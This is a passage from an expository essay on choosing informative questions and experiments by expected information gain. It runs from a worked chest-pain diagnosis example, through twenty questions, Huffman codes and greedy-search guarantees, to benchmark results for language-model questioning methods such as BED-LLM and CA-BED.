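Which experiment is best can depend on whether uncertainty is measured by variance or entropy. Suppose a laboratory can measure only one of two unrelated quantities, both in milligrams. Measuring the first would cut its variance from 100 to 50, a reduction of 50, and measuring the second would cut its variance from 1 to 0.1, a reduction of only 0.9. But if all the quantities involved are normally distributed, the information gains are 0.5 bits for the first and 1.66 bits for the second, because the gain depends on the proportion by which the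 variance falls. The first measurement is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid large errors, even though the second gives more bits.

DeGroot's approach also explains why relative entropy can measure the information in a single answer. DeGroot compares the best decision after the answer with the one the person would have made without it, and judges both by the posterior. If the patient says that meals don't make the pain worse, a doctor who still reported the old probabilities would expect a score of −2.036, while one who updated them would expect −1.758. The gain is 0.278, the relative entropy of that answer, even though the answer left the doctor more uncertain.

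Any suitably regular convex function arises from some decision problem, so choosing a measure of uncertainty in effect means choosing a decision problem too. DeGroot concludes that there is no clear line between measures of information that involve a utility and those that seem to need only probabilities. Ginebra defines information still more broadly; the essential requirement is that a measure agree with Blackwell's ordering. Some of the measures this allows can't be written as the expected reduction in uncertainty from an experiment.

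In *The distinction between inference and decision*, Lindley (1977) later gave a different reason for keeping knowledge apart from decisions, which is that every decision that depends on an unknown quantity needs the same posterior for it. This is a good reason to publish posteriors but a weaker reason to choose experiments by entropy, because people who need the same posterior can still differ about which parts of it they need to be sharp. A doctor who wants to name the disease and a doctor who reports probabilities would use the same posterior, yet they should ask different questions.

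Someone who accepts the logarithmic score still has to say what they want to learn. A researcher might want to learn a drug's average effect or to predict how the next patient will respond. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the experiment that gives the most information about one does not always give the most about the other. In the models they studied, choosing the best experiment for the average effect gave up much less information about the next outcome than choosing the best experiment for the next outcome gave up about the average effect.

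Bernardo's result therefore fully justifies using expected information gain for anyone who has to report probabilities and accepts the logarithmic score. Scientists who publish for readers with many different purposes may be close to that position. For someone with a particular decision to make, expected information gain is a substitute for the real utility, and it may or may not be a good one.

### Using information as a stand-in

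Good and Card proposed in 1971 that doctors should knowingly use expected information as a substitute for expected utility. They started from the principle that a doctor should maximise expected utility, allowing for both the patient's health and the various costs of diagnosis. But it is hard to estimate utilities and to work backwards through a large tree of possible tests and results, so they suggested that doctors instead maximise "quasi-utilities", which are easier to calculate.

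Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, identify Good and Card's work as apparently the first use of information theory in medical diagnosis. Good and Card considered relative entropy, the expected information gain (which they called mean information transfer) and the expected weight of evidence. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

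A quasi-utility is useful if it leads to choices about as good as those based on the real utility. Expected information gain works fairly well for the doctor who only wants to name the right disease. Using it, the doctor would ask about meals and then be right 64% of the time, compared with 66% after the better question. It can do much worse if one disease is far more dangerous to miss than the others, because entropy doesn't measure that danger.

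### Choosing the next experiment after seeing the last

An experimenter can plan every experiment in advance or choose each one based on earlier results. An experimenter who chooses as they go recalculates the expected information gains after each result, as the doctor did before asking a second question. Paninski describes this procedure for fitting a model to data, where the experimenter chooses each new input to maximise the information expected from the response, given all the observations so far.

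Suppose the doctor has asked about meals and can now either press on the chest or ask whether exertion brings on the pain. In this invented example, 80% of patients with acute coronary syndrome would say yes about exertion, as would 10% of other patients. As before, for a given disease, the answer about meals doesn't change the probability of either of the other two results.

| Answer about meals | Expected gain from pressing on the chest | Expected gain from asking about exertion |
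|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.141 bits | 0.105 bits |
| No | 0.234 bits | 0.309 bits |

If meals make the pain worse, the doctor should press on the chest next. If they don't, acute coronary syndrome has become more likely, and asking about exertion is better. A fixed list of two questions would give one of these patients the wrong second question.

Greedy questioning means choosing each question for its immediate gain, without planning later ones. DeGroot proves that expected gains add up over successive questions for every measure of information that comes from a decision problem, though some statisticians, including Lindley, have taken this to be a special property of entropy. For the doctor who wants to name the right disease, pressing on the chest adds 0.160 to the probability of being right, and then asking about meals adds 0.006. In the opposite order, asking about meals adds 0.140 and pressing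 on the chest adds 0.026, for the same total of 0.166.

### Why the gain is hard to compute

With four diseases and two possible answers, all these sums are short enough to do by hand. But many scientific experiments have continuous unknowns, which can take any value in a range. In an example from sahel13, a researcher planning a trial of a diabetes drug wants to know its maximum effect, the dose that produces half of that effect, and how patients do without the drug. Each patient's measured response is continuous too.

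To score one design, the researcher needs the probability of each possible set of responses, averaged over all the values the three unknowns might have. This average usually has no formula. The researcher then has to take its logarithm, average again over all the possible responses, and repeat the work for every candidate design.

The most direct method, nested Monte Carlo, replaces both averages with random samples. A computer draws values for the unknowns from the prior and simulates a result. It then makes fresh draws from the prior to estimate how probable that result was overall. However, the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, which makes the information gain look too high. For the question about meals, the true gain is 0.278 bits, but with one fresh draw per simulated answer the method would give 0.600 bits on average. With two draws it would give 0.439, and with ten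 0.305. More draws reduce the error but take more computing time.

Other estimators replace the hard-to-compute probabilities with an approximation, often a neural network trained on simulated experiments. If the network approximates the posterior, its errors can only lower the estimated gain on average, for the same reason that a dishonest report lowers the expected logarithmic score. If it approximates the overall probability of the results, its errors can only raise the estimate on average. A researcher who calculates both therefore has a range that contains the true gain, apart from sampling error. For experiments in sequence, researchers can train a network beforehand to choose each design based on the results so far, which leaves almost no computing to do between experiments.

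## How close does the most informative question come to the shortest questioning?

A doctor who always asks the question with the highest expected information gain isn't planning ahead, and may ask more questions than necessary. The simplest setting in which to measure how many more is the game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with as few yes/no questions as possible, on average. Suppose the doctor plays this game with someone who knows the patient's disease and will truthfully answer any yes/no question about it.

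### A plan of questions is a code

Any plan gives each disease its own sequence of answers. The doctor could ask about reflux, then muscle strain, then acute coronary syndrome, and stop as soon as only one disease is left:

| Disease | Probability | Answers | Questions | Probability × questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.50 | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Muscle strain | 0.30 | no, yes | 2 | 0.60 |
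| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.15 | no, no, yes | 3 | 0.45 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | no, no, no | 3 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | | 1.70 |

The average is 1.70 questions, compared with an entropy of 1.648 bits. If the doctor began by asking whether the cause was harmless or dangerous, every game would take two questions.

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the sequences of answers become the codewords 1, 01, 001 and 000. Finding the shortest plan is therefore the same problem as finding the shortest code for a message, which David Huffman solved in 1952 by working backwards. The least likely diseases should have the longest sequences, and there is always a best plan in which the sequences for the two least likely diseases differ only in the last answer. The doctor can therefore treat acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism as one disease with probability 0.20, and repeat the step. The two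 least likely are now this pair and muscle strain, which together have probability 0.50, and the last step combines them with reflux. In reverse, these steps give the plan in the table, so no plan averages fewer than 1.70 questions.

The average number of questions can never be lower than the entropy, because identifying the disease removes all 1.648 bits, expected gains add up over successive questions, and no yes/no question has an expected gain of more than one bit. The plan in the table comes close to this limit because its questions split the remaining probability fairly evenly. The expected gain is 1 bit for the question about reflux, 0.971 bits for muscle strain, and 0.811 bits for acute coronary syndrome, but the doctor asks the last question in only a fifth of games.

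The best plan's average is also always less than one question above the entropy. This can be shown with a plan that sets each disease's number of questions to its surprisal, rounded up to a whole number. In the chest-pain example, this gives 1, 2, 3 and 5. A plan with these lengths always exists, because each disease takes up a share of the possible answer sequences no larger than its probability. Rounding up adds less than one question per disease, so the average is less than H + 1. The gap is largest when the questioner is already nearly sure. If one of two diseases has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.081 bits, but confirming the disease still takes one question.

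Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, express the excess over the entropy as a relative entropy. Asking 1, 2, 3 and 3 questions would have no excess if the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, as they were for Benish's patient with four possible diseases. The relative entropy between the chest-pain prior and these probabilities is 0.052 bits, which equals the difference between the average of 1.70 questions and the entropy of 1.648 bits.

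### Is the most informative question part of the best plan?

When answers contain no noise, a question's expected information gain is the entropy of its answer, so the most informative question is the one that splits the probability most evenly. In the chest-pain example, that is the question about reflux, which splits the probability exactly in half.

But this doesn't always work, even when the doctor may ask anything. Suppose there are five possible diseases, one with a probability of 0.40 and four with 0.15 each. The most even split groups the most likely disease with one other, for a total of 0.55, and leaves the remaining three with 0.45. Asking which group contains the disease has an expected gain of 0.993 bits, while asking only about the most likely disease has a gain of 0.971 bits. Yet starting with the more informative question takes at least 2.30 questions on average, and starting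 with the other can take 2.20. If the answer to the less informative question is no, four equally likely diseases remain, and two more questions can identify the right one by splitting them evenly each time. The more informative question can leave three equally likely diseases, which no yes-or-no question can split evenly.

Greedy questioning takes only a tenth of a question more on average here than Huffman's method. It picks the questions in order from the first, without accounting for how well the remaining possibilities will divide. Huffman's method plans the last questions first and works back to the start.

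In twenty questions, players must also finish by naming the object and hearing a yes, which Huffman's plan doesn't require. In the chest-pain plan, three noes leave pulmonary embolism as the only possibility, but the doctor hasn't named it. Asking about it adds a question one time in twenty and raises the average to 1.75. Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, prove that the best average under this rule still lies between H and H + 1.

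Requiring the game to end with a yes can change which plan is best. Take four objects with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Without this rule, Huffman's plan divides them into pairs and always takes two questions. With it, the plan averages 2.4 questions, because the less likely object in each pair needs one more. Guessing the objects one at a time, starting with the most likely, averages 2.3. Gill and Wu show that for four objects under this rule, guessing one at a time always takes fewer questions on average than dividing into pairs, unless all four are equally likely.

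### How many different questions does a good plan need?

With n objects, there are 2ⁿ groups a question might ask about, and many of them would make odd questions. Dagan and colleagues asked how well a questioner can do with a smaller set of questions. If the objects have a natural order, as dates and names do, comparisons such as "Is it before Tuesday?" guarantee an average of at most H + 2 questions. They can't guarantee H + 1. Suppose an appointment is on Monday with probability 0.01, Tuesday with 0.98 and Wednesday with 0.01. The entropy is 0.161 bits, but confirming Tuesday takes two comparisons, so the average is 1.99 questions. Asking "Is it Tuesday?" first reduces the average to 1.02.

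Dagan and colleagues prove that comparisons and questions about single objects are always enough to identify the object in an average of at most H + 1 questions. Their method is to ask about the most probable object if its probability exceeds 0.3, and otherwise to ask the comparison that splits the probability most evenly. It therefore sometimes checks a likely object even when a comparison would be more informative. For 100 objects, the method needs a set of about 200 possible questions to choose from, while Huffman's could use any of 2¹⁰⁰.

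Matching Huffman's average exactly requires a much larger stock of questions, which grows exponentially with the number of objects, n. Dagan and colleagues show that about 1.25ⁿ questions are enough for every possible set of probabilities, and that for infinitely many values of n, a much smaller stock is not enough. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, find that the base of 1.25 is a worst case, which applies when n is close to 1.25 times a power of two. For other values of n the base is smaller, but never below 1.236.

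### When only some questions are available

A real doctor has a limited list of questions and tests, and the best plan can use only those. The doctor can't ask "Is it reflux or a pulmonary embolism?" and expect the patient to know. We still assume for now that each disease fully determines every answer.

Finding the best plan from such a list is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a proof that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a plan whose average number of questions is within a given factor of the minimum, if that factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

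The usual shortcut is generalised binary search, which chooses the question expected to eliminate the most probability. If the answer is yes with probability q, a yes eliminates 1 − q and a no eliminates q, so the question eliminates 2q(1 − q) on average. Both this average and the entropy of the answer are highest when q is 1/2 and fall symmetrically on either side. For yes/no questions without noise, generalised binary search and greedy information gain therefore choose the same question.

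Binary search works well because its questions have diminishing returns, a property Golovin and Krause call adaptive submodularity. The probability that a question is expected to eliminate cannot rise as other answers come in, since those answers may already have eliminated some of the same hypotheses. A question that would be very useful later in the best plan is therefore already useful, and a greedy questioner has reason to ask it.

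Golovin and colleagues concluded that binary search needs, on average, at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This multiple is about 4 for the chest-pain prior and about 15 for a million equally likely hypotheses. Their proof used a general theorem about greedy choices with diminishing returns, which Golovin and Krause had introduced in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). In 2017, Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause's corrected version replaces the multiple with its square, about 16 for the chest-pain prior.

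The general theorem is false even with the square. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, give a counterexample in which someone is looking for a single success among four hidden coin flips. One test shows whether flip 1 or flip 2 was a success, another covers flips 3 and 4, and a third covers flips 1 and 3. A fourth, more expensive test always succeeds. The first three tests look equally good at the start. The best plan uses the two that don't overlap, but a greedy searcher may start with the third, which makes each of the others partly redundant. With suitable probabilities, the greedy plan then costs 15% more than the best one, although both versions of the theorem imply that it would be optimal here.

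The counterexample isn't a game of identifying a hypothesis, so it invalidates the proof of the original bound for binary search without refuting the bound itself. Golovin and Krause also credit Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004) with separate proofs that the multiple grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/p_min. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) replace the false general theorem with a weaker one. They prove that greedy choices come within a factor of 4(1 + ln Q) of the optimum, where Q is the total amount to cover. For binary search among n equally likely hypotheses, Q is n − 1, the number of wrong hypotheses. The constant is worse than in the original claim, but logarithmic growth is still about the best that any fast method can guarantee.

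A single very unlikely hypothesis makes 1/p_min enormous, even though that hypothesis is almost never true. Kosaraju and colleagues avoided this by raising the smallest probabilities to a floor of roughly 1/n² before choosing the questions. The raised probabilities add up to at most about 1/n. A plan that eliminates at least one hypothesis with each question never needs more than n questions, so the change adds at most about one question to the average. The multiple then grows only with the logarithm of n.

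### When the exact hypothesis doesn't matter

A doctor often doesn't need to identify the exact disease. An emergency doctor may only need to know whether the cause is dangerous, and several diseases may call for the same treatment. Golovin and colleagues study this problem by dividing the hypotheses into classes and trying to identify only the correct class.

They show that binary search can then do very badly. Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely diseases, of which only number 100 is dangerous, and there are 100 tests that each detect one disease. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient is in danger needs only test 100. But binary search ignores which disease is dangerous, so all the tests tie, each expected to eliminate 1.98% of the probability. If the doctor breaks ties by running the tests in numerical order, she needs about 50 tests on average. Breaking ties at random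 takes about 34. With n diseases, numerical order takes about n/2 times as many tests as necessary.

Measuring entropy over the classes fixes the problem in this example. Test 100 has an expected gain of 0.081 bits about whether the patient is in danger, and each of the others has about 0.0001. But this introduces a new problem, because the answers to some questions are useful only in combination.

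Suppose a hospital has a perfect test for dangerous causes of chest pain but reports the result as the letter A or B. A means dangerous on a random half of days, and B does on the rest. Under the chest-pain prior, the probability of a dangerous cause is 0.20, so the entropy of whether the cause is dangerous is 0.722 bits. The letter alone has an expected information gain of zero, because A is equally likely whether or not the cause is dangerous. Learning which letter means dangerous that day also has a gain of zero, because that doesn't depend on the patient. Learning both has a gain of 0.722 bits, because together they reveal whether the cause is dangerous. A greedy doctor who scored each question separately would choose any question with a positive gain over either of these.

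Benish's pair of blood readings also had a higher gain together than separately, but each reading had some gain alone. Here neither question does, so a greedy doctor has no reason to choose either. Planning two questions ahead would find the pair, but if the hospital split the key into two parts that were useless without each other, the doctor would have to plan three ahead.

Golovin and colleagues use this effect to build a problem in which greedy questioning fails on a large scale. In medical terms, it could look like this. There are 1,024 equally likely diseases, numbered in binary with ten digits, and patients come in two equally common types. The doctor wants to know only the disease, so each disease is a class containing two hypotheses, one for each type. Three kinds of test are available:

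- One test reveals the patient's type.
- Ten tests each report one digit of the disease's number, but the report is reversed for one type of patient.
- Another 1,024 tests each check for a single disease.

A doctor who first finds out the type can then read the ten digits and name the disease after 11 tests. But as a first test, the type has an expected gain of zero, and so does each digit. Checking for a single disease has an expected gain of about 0.01 bits. The greedy doctor therefore checks for diseases one by one, and after each negative result faces the same choice with one fewer disease. This takes about 512 tests on average.

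With n hypotheses in all, the greedy rule needs at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many tests as the optimum, about 47 times as many in this example. Changing the measure of uncertainty wouldn't help. Golovin and colleagues prove that every greedy rule based only on how an answer would change the probabilities of the classes fails in the same way, including the rule that chooses each test for the immediate improvement it brings to the decision.

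### Cutting the edges between classes

Golovin and colleagues' remedy, EC², counts progress that doesn't yet show in the probabilities of the classes. It draws a line, or edge, between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes and gives it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The doctor asks the question expected to cut the most weight and stops when no edges are left, because all the remaining hypotheses then belong to one class.

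The coded report example has four hypotheses, because the report is either harmless or dangerous and uses one of two keys. The harmless hypotheses have a probability of 0.40 each and the dangerous ones 0.10. Four edges connect harmless hypotheses to dangerous ones, each with weight 0.04. Learning either the key or the letter rules out one hypothesis of each kind and cuts three of the four edges. Either question therefore scores 0.12 out of a possible 0.16, although neither answer alone changes the probability that the patient is in danger. Asking the other question then cuts the last edge.

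Edge cutting also solves the two larger examples. When only disease 100 is dangerous, all 99 edges lead to it, and test 100 cuts them all whatever the result. Any other test cuts about two on average. With the 1,024 diseases, the doctor finishes in 11 tests. Learning the patient's type cuts three-quarters of the weight, while checking for a single disease cuts only about 0.3% on average.

Golovin and colleagues used the general theorem that later turned out to be false to guarantee that edge cutting takes at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as long as the optimum. The replacement theorem still gives a bound. With n equally likely hypotheses there are fewer than n²/2 edges, so edge cutting takes at most 4(1 + 2 ln n) times as long as the optimum. For the 2,048 hypotheses in the last example, this multiple is about 65, which doesn't guarantee an improvement on the greedy doctor, who took 47 times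 as long as the optimum. With about a million hypotheses, edge cutting takes at most about 115 times as long as the best plan, while greedy information gain can take more than 13,000 times as long.

The method also covers noisy answers. Some patients with reflux say that meals make the pain worse and others say they don't, so "reflux, would say yes" and "reflux, would say no" can be separate hypotheses in the same class. But each extra yes/no question doubles the number of hypotheses, so four diseases and twenty questions make more than four million.

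Golovin and colleagues therefore developed a faster approximation, EffECXtive, and tested it on simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries. The task was to identify which of four economic theories had produced the choices. With each theory's parameters fixed, EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than greedy information gain, which did better than random questions. Binary search did worse than random questions. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. This experiment suggests that greedy information gain can do well when a problem lacks the particular structure that the disastrous cases need.

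When answers are noisy, edge cutting needs a score that doesn't reward uninformative tests. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, first consider keeping every edge but shrinking its weight according to how well the hypotheses at its ends predicted the answer. In their example, three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only the last is in a class of its own. A noiseless test that identifies the first hypothesis removes an expected weight of 0.112. A coin toss removes 0.18, because each side has a likelihood of one half under every hypothesis, so all the edges shrink even though the toss doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. Chen and colleagues correct the score so that an uninformative test gets zero. For yes/no tests that are equally noisy under every hypothesis, they prove that the resulting method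 is competitive with the best plan that meets a somewhat stricter limit on errors.

### When greedy questioning is exactly optimal

Noise can also make the problem easier. In *Twenty Questions with Noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) consider a searcher trying to locate a point, such as the position of an object along a line. The searcher may ask whether the point lies in any chosen region, but the answer is sometimes wrong. The aim is to minimize expected entropy after a fixed number of questions. Jedynak and colleagues prove that, for this aim, choosing each question for its immediate information gain is optimal over the whole sequence.

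The proof depends on there being a maximum expected gain per question, C, which communication engineers call the capacity of the channel. No plan of N questions can therefore reduce the entropy by more than N × C on average. A greedy searcher achieves an expected gain of exactly C with every question. This is possible because the point can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so whatever the earlier answers were, some region has exactly the probability of containing the point that gives a gain of C. If yes and no are equally likely to be wrong, that probability is one half, and the searcher can ask whether the point lies to the left of the median of the current probability distribution.

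If answers are right 80% of the time, C is 0.278 bits, the same as the expected gain of asking about meals in the chest-pain example. That question was equally noisy for every disease and split the probability exactly in half, so no yes/no question with that much noise could have had a higher expected gain. Twenty such questions about a position would reduce the entropy by 5.56 bits, equivalent to narrowing the search to about 1/47 of the original range. If the answers were always right, twenty questions would narrow it to about a millionth.

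The freedom to ask about any region is essential. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) has a similar result for learning people's preferences from their choices: if the researcher can invent alternatives freely, every question reduces the entropy by the same amount, whatever the earlier answers were. The doctor considering four diseases soon loses this freedom. After a yes about meals, reflux has a probability of 0.80, so no group of diseases has a probability near one half. Even if the doctor could ask about any group and get answers that were right 80% of the time, the best next question would have a gain of only 0.182 bits. A doctor with few hypotheses may therefore have to choose between a good question now and a better choice of questions later.

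The goal matters too. Jedynak and colleagues fix the number of questions and measure success by entropy, while a game of twenty questions continues until the player knows the answer. Jedynak and colleagues are also trying to find the position itself. If they wanted only some feature of it, the problem with classes could return.

Even without noise, greedy questioning can stop being exactly optimal when the answers are richer. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) considers a search for several objects at once, in which each answer gives the number of objects in the chosen region. It shows that greedy questioning reduces entropy at least as well as a fixed list of questions that comes within a factor of two of the optimum.

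Jedynak and colleagues also assume that errors are random and independent, so asking the same question again gives fresh information. That assumption doesn't hold when an opponent chooses when to lie. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) studies twenty questions with up to k false answers and finds that the best plan takes roughly H + k × H₂ questions, where H₂ is the average logarithm of the surprisal. With about a million equally likely objects, each allowed lie adds about 4.3 questions to the 20 needed when every answer is true.

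A patient who misremembers whether the pain followed a meal will probably give the same wrong answer when asked twice. When errors persist like this, a lot depends on whether the answers to different questions are independent once the disease is known. The chest-pain example assumed that they are, which rules out pairs like the letter and its key, because those are linked even when the doctor knows the disease. Chen and colleagues point out that the assumption can fail if the doctor is choosing a treatment rather than identifying the disease. Test results may be independent among patients with the same condition but linked among patients who need the same treatment, because that group contains several conditions.

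A strong guarantee requires more than independence. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain is close to optimal under persistent noise if the possible answers remain sufficiently distinguishable. If the noise makes them too similar, greedy questioning can miss the informative tests.

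## Do language models ask better questions when information gain chooses them?

The guarantees for greedy questioning assume that the hypotheses, possible questions and likelihoods are already specified. In an ordinary conversation, nobody has specified them. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, can supply rough versions by listing hypotheses, proposing questions and estimating how likely each answer would be if a given hypothesis were true. Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, uses these to calculate which question has the highest expected information gain. It works with existing models without further training.

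### How BED-LLM chooses a question

In twenty questions, each turn goes like this:

1. The model lists varied hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. The program aims for at least 15.
2. The program checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2 under a hypothesis, the program discards that hypothesis. It treats the rest as equally likely.
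3. The model proposes 15 questions that should divide the remaining hypotheses fairly evenly.
4. The model estimates the probability of each answer to each question under each hypothesis, and the program uses these probabilities to calculate the expected gains.
5. The program asks the question with the highest gain, adds the answer to the conversation and starts again, keeping the old hypotheses that still fit.

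If only one hypothesis is left, the program asks whether it is the right one.

The calculation in step 4 starts from the answers, as in the shortcut for the doctor's question about meals:

expected information gain ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

N is the number of hypotheses, pₙ is the set of answer probabilities if hypothesis n is true, and p̄ is the average of those N sets. The second term is the noise.

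Suppose the hypotheses are the four chest-pain diagnoses, and the model's likelihoods match the doctor's. The probability that meals make the pain worse is 0.8 for reflux and 0.2 for each of the others. BED-LLM treats all four diagnoses as equally likely, so the average is 0.35. The entropy of the answer is 0.934 bits and the noise is 0.722 bits, so the estimated gain is 0.212 bits. Pressing on the chest has an estimated gain of 0.183 bits, so BED-LLM would choose the question about meals, as the doctor would. The equal weighting makes its estimate for that question lower than the doctor's 0.278 bits.

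A small sample of hypotheses may be enough to choose a good question. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with ten hypotheses as with 85.

### Discarding hypotheses that contradict earlier answers

Step 2 is needed because models often suggest hypotheses that don't fit the conversation, even though step 1 asks for ones that do. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the target was a man often associated with civil rights or social justice, yet its 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

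Models also suggest the same few hypotheses too often. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 independent suggestions for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, most were for the same handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a varied list all at once.

The filter is cruder than Bayes' rule. In the chest-pain example, every disease gives both answers about meals a probability of at least 0.2, so the filter would keep all four diseases and treat them as equally likely whatever the patient said. Bayes' rule would raise reflux from 0.25 to 0.57 after a yes. If pressing on the chest brought on the pain, the filter would discard reflux, while Bayes' rule would leave it at 0.08. The expected gain in step 4 assumes a Bayesian update that the program doesn't make. This mismatch matters less for questions with nearly certain answers, such as whether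 a penguin is a bird.

### How much the method helps in twenty questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. They ran the tests with six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. The questioner knew only the category, and a language model that knew the target answered. After each turn, the researchers recorded the questioner's best guess without telling it whether the guess was right. The success rate is the share of targets the questioner had identified by the end of the game.

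Choudhury and colleagues report an average rise of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting, which just asks the model for its next question. That figure matches the average of their results for the five models other than Mistral Large. The average rise across all six models is 40.4 points.

They also tested simpler methods and versions of BED-LLM with one part changed:

| Method | GPT-4o on animals | Average of all 18 results |
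|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 30.3% |
| Direct prompting, with reasoning before each question | 62% | 39.5% |
| Even splitting of the filtered hypotheses | 83% | 55.4% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 70.7% |
| BED-LLM without the noise term | 88% | 57.6% |
| BED-LLM measuring uncertainty over hypotheses instead of answers | 70% | 42.2% |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25% | 26.8% |
| BED-LLM with the model picking the question by its own judgement | 70% | 38.6% |

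With 100 targets, each success rate has a standard error of up to five points, so the gap between GPT-4o's 93% and 88% is only weak evidence by itself. But the full method did best with every model on every set of targets.

BED-LLM outperforms direct prompting partly because it asks better questions and partly because its filter gives it a more accurate list to guess from. The last row of the table is a fairer test of question choice, because the program filters hypotheses and generates candidate questions as in BED-LLM, but the model picks the question it rates most informative. Choosing by calculated information gain instead raises the average success rate from 38.6% to 70.7%. The models could evidently propose good questions but were poor at picking the best one.

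Filtering matters at least as much. Without it, the average fell below that of direct prompting, so calculating information gain over the wrong hypotheses was worse than not calculating it.

Even splitting assumes that each hypothesis fully determines the answer. BED-LLM without the noise term uses the model's answer probabilities but ignores how noisy each question is. It does only slightly better than even splitting. Including the noise term adds 13 points on average, and nearly 20 for celebrities, perhaps because questions about people more often have debatable answers. The noise term requires no extra calls to the model, since both terms use the same probabilities.

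### Why the two formulas stop agreeing

The doctor could calculate the gain starting from either the disease or the answer and get the same result, because all the probabilities came from one coherent set of beliefs. A language model's probabilities usually aren't coherent. Having it pick an animal and then answer a question about it gives the combinations of animal and answer different probabilities than having it pick an answer and then an animal to match.

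BED-LLM relies on the model's probabilities for the two or three possible answers to each question. The alternative relies on its probabilities for hypotheses, which could be any animal or person the model can name, and the model tends to put far too much probability on a few of them. The alternative is also much slower. With Qwen2.5 72B, it took about 41 hours to play the 100 animal games, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for direct prompting.

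Choudhury and colleagues argue that whether to measure uncertainty over the hypotheses or over the answers should depend on which is simpler. If the hypotheses were a short list and the answers were free text, measuring uncertainty over the hypotheses could be better.

The model also usually did better when it estimated an answer from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the earlier conversation. Including the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. If the hypothesis is a penguin, the earlier answers are irrelevant to whether it can fly, but they may still distort the model's estimate.

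### Film tastes and mismatched answerers

In a second experiment, the model had five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films, which is harder to identify than an animal. Choudhury and colleagues took the ratings of 200 real users from a film database and had a language model turn each set into a paragraph describing the user's tastes. Another model then answered questions as that user. After each answer, the questioning model recommended ten films, and the answering model rated them from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the profile.

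BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, though direct prompting came closer to matching it than in twenty questions. Without the noise term, BED-LLM lost its advantage.

In most of the twenty-questions tests, the questioner and the answerer were copies of the same model. This could inflate BED-LLM's results, because the questioner may predict its own copy's answers unusually well. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also paired different models, and BED-LLM still beat both even splitting and direct prompting. In the film test, its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. This is encouraging for use with people, whose answers also differ from a model's predictions, but no people took part in these conversations.

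### Planning ahead with Uncertainty of Thoughts

BED-LLM is greedy, but Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu et al., 2024) looks further ahead. It simulates a tree of possible questions and yes/no answers, and chooses the question whose branches narrow down the hypotheses fastest. But it assumes that each hypothesis fully determines the answer, so one misleading answer can permanently eliminate the right hypothesis.

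Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, kept the tree but replaced elimination with Bayesian updating. Their method, CA-BED, asks the model for the probability of each answer and moves these estimates towards an uninformative value, in case they are wrong. It stops once one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 111 common targets for twenty questions, and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each:

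| Method | Twenty questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened updates | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |

All the methods except direct prompting used the same planning depth, so planning doesn't explain the differences among them. In twenty questions, most of the improvement came from no longer eliminating hypotheses outright. The games also got longer, from an average of 7.2 turns with Uncertainty of Thoughts to 12.8 with either method that avoided outright elimination.

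A further test makes it less clear that CA-BED's questions were better. Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it for the solution. In the murder mysteries, it was right 94.9% of the time from the directly prompted conversations and 43.0% from CA-BED's. In twenty questions, the figures were 94.6% and 85.6%. Arnould and colleagues suggest that direct prompting often leads to explicit guesses, which give the answer away when confirmed. Even so, the original success rates may reflect both how good each method's questions were and how well it drew conclusions from the answers.

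### Training a model on information gain

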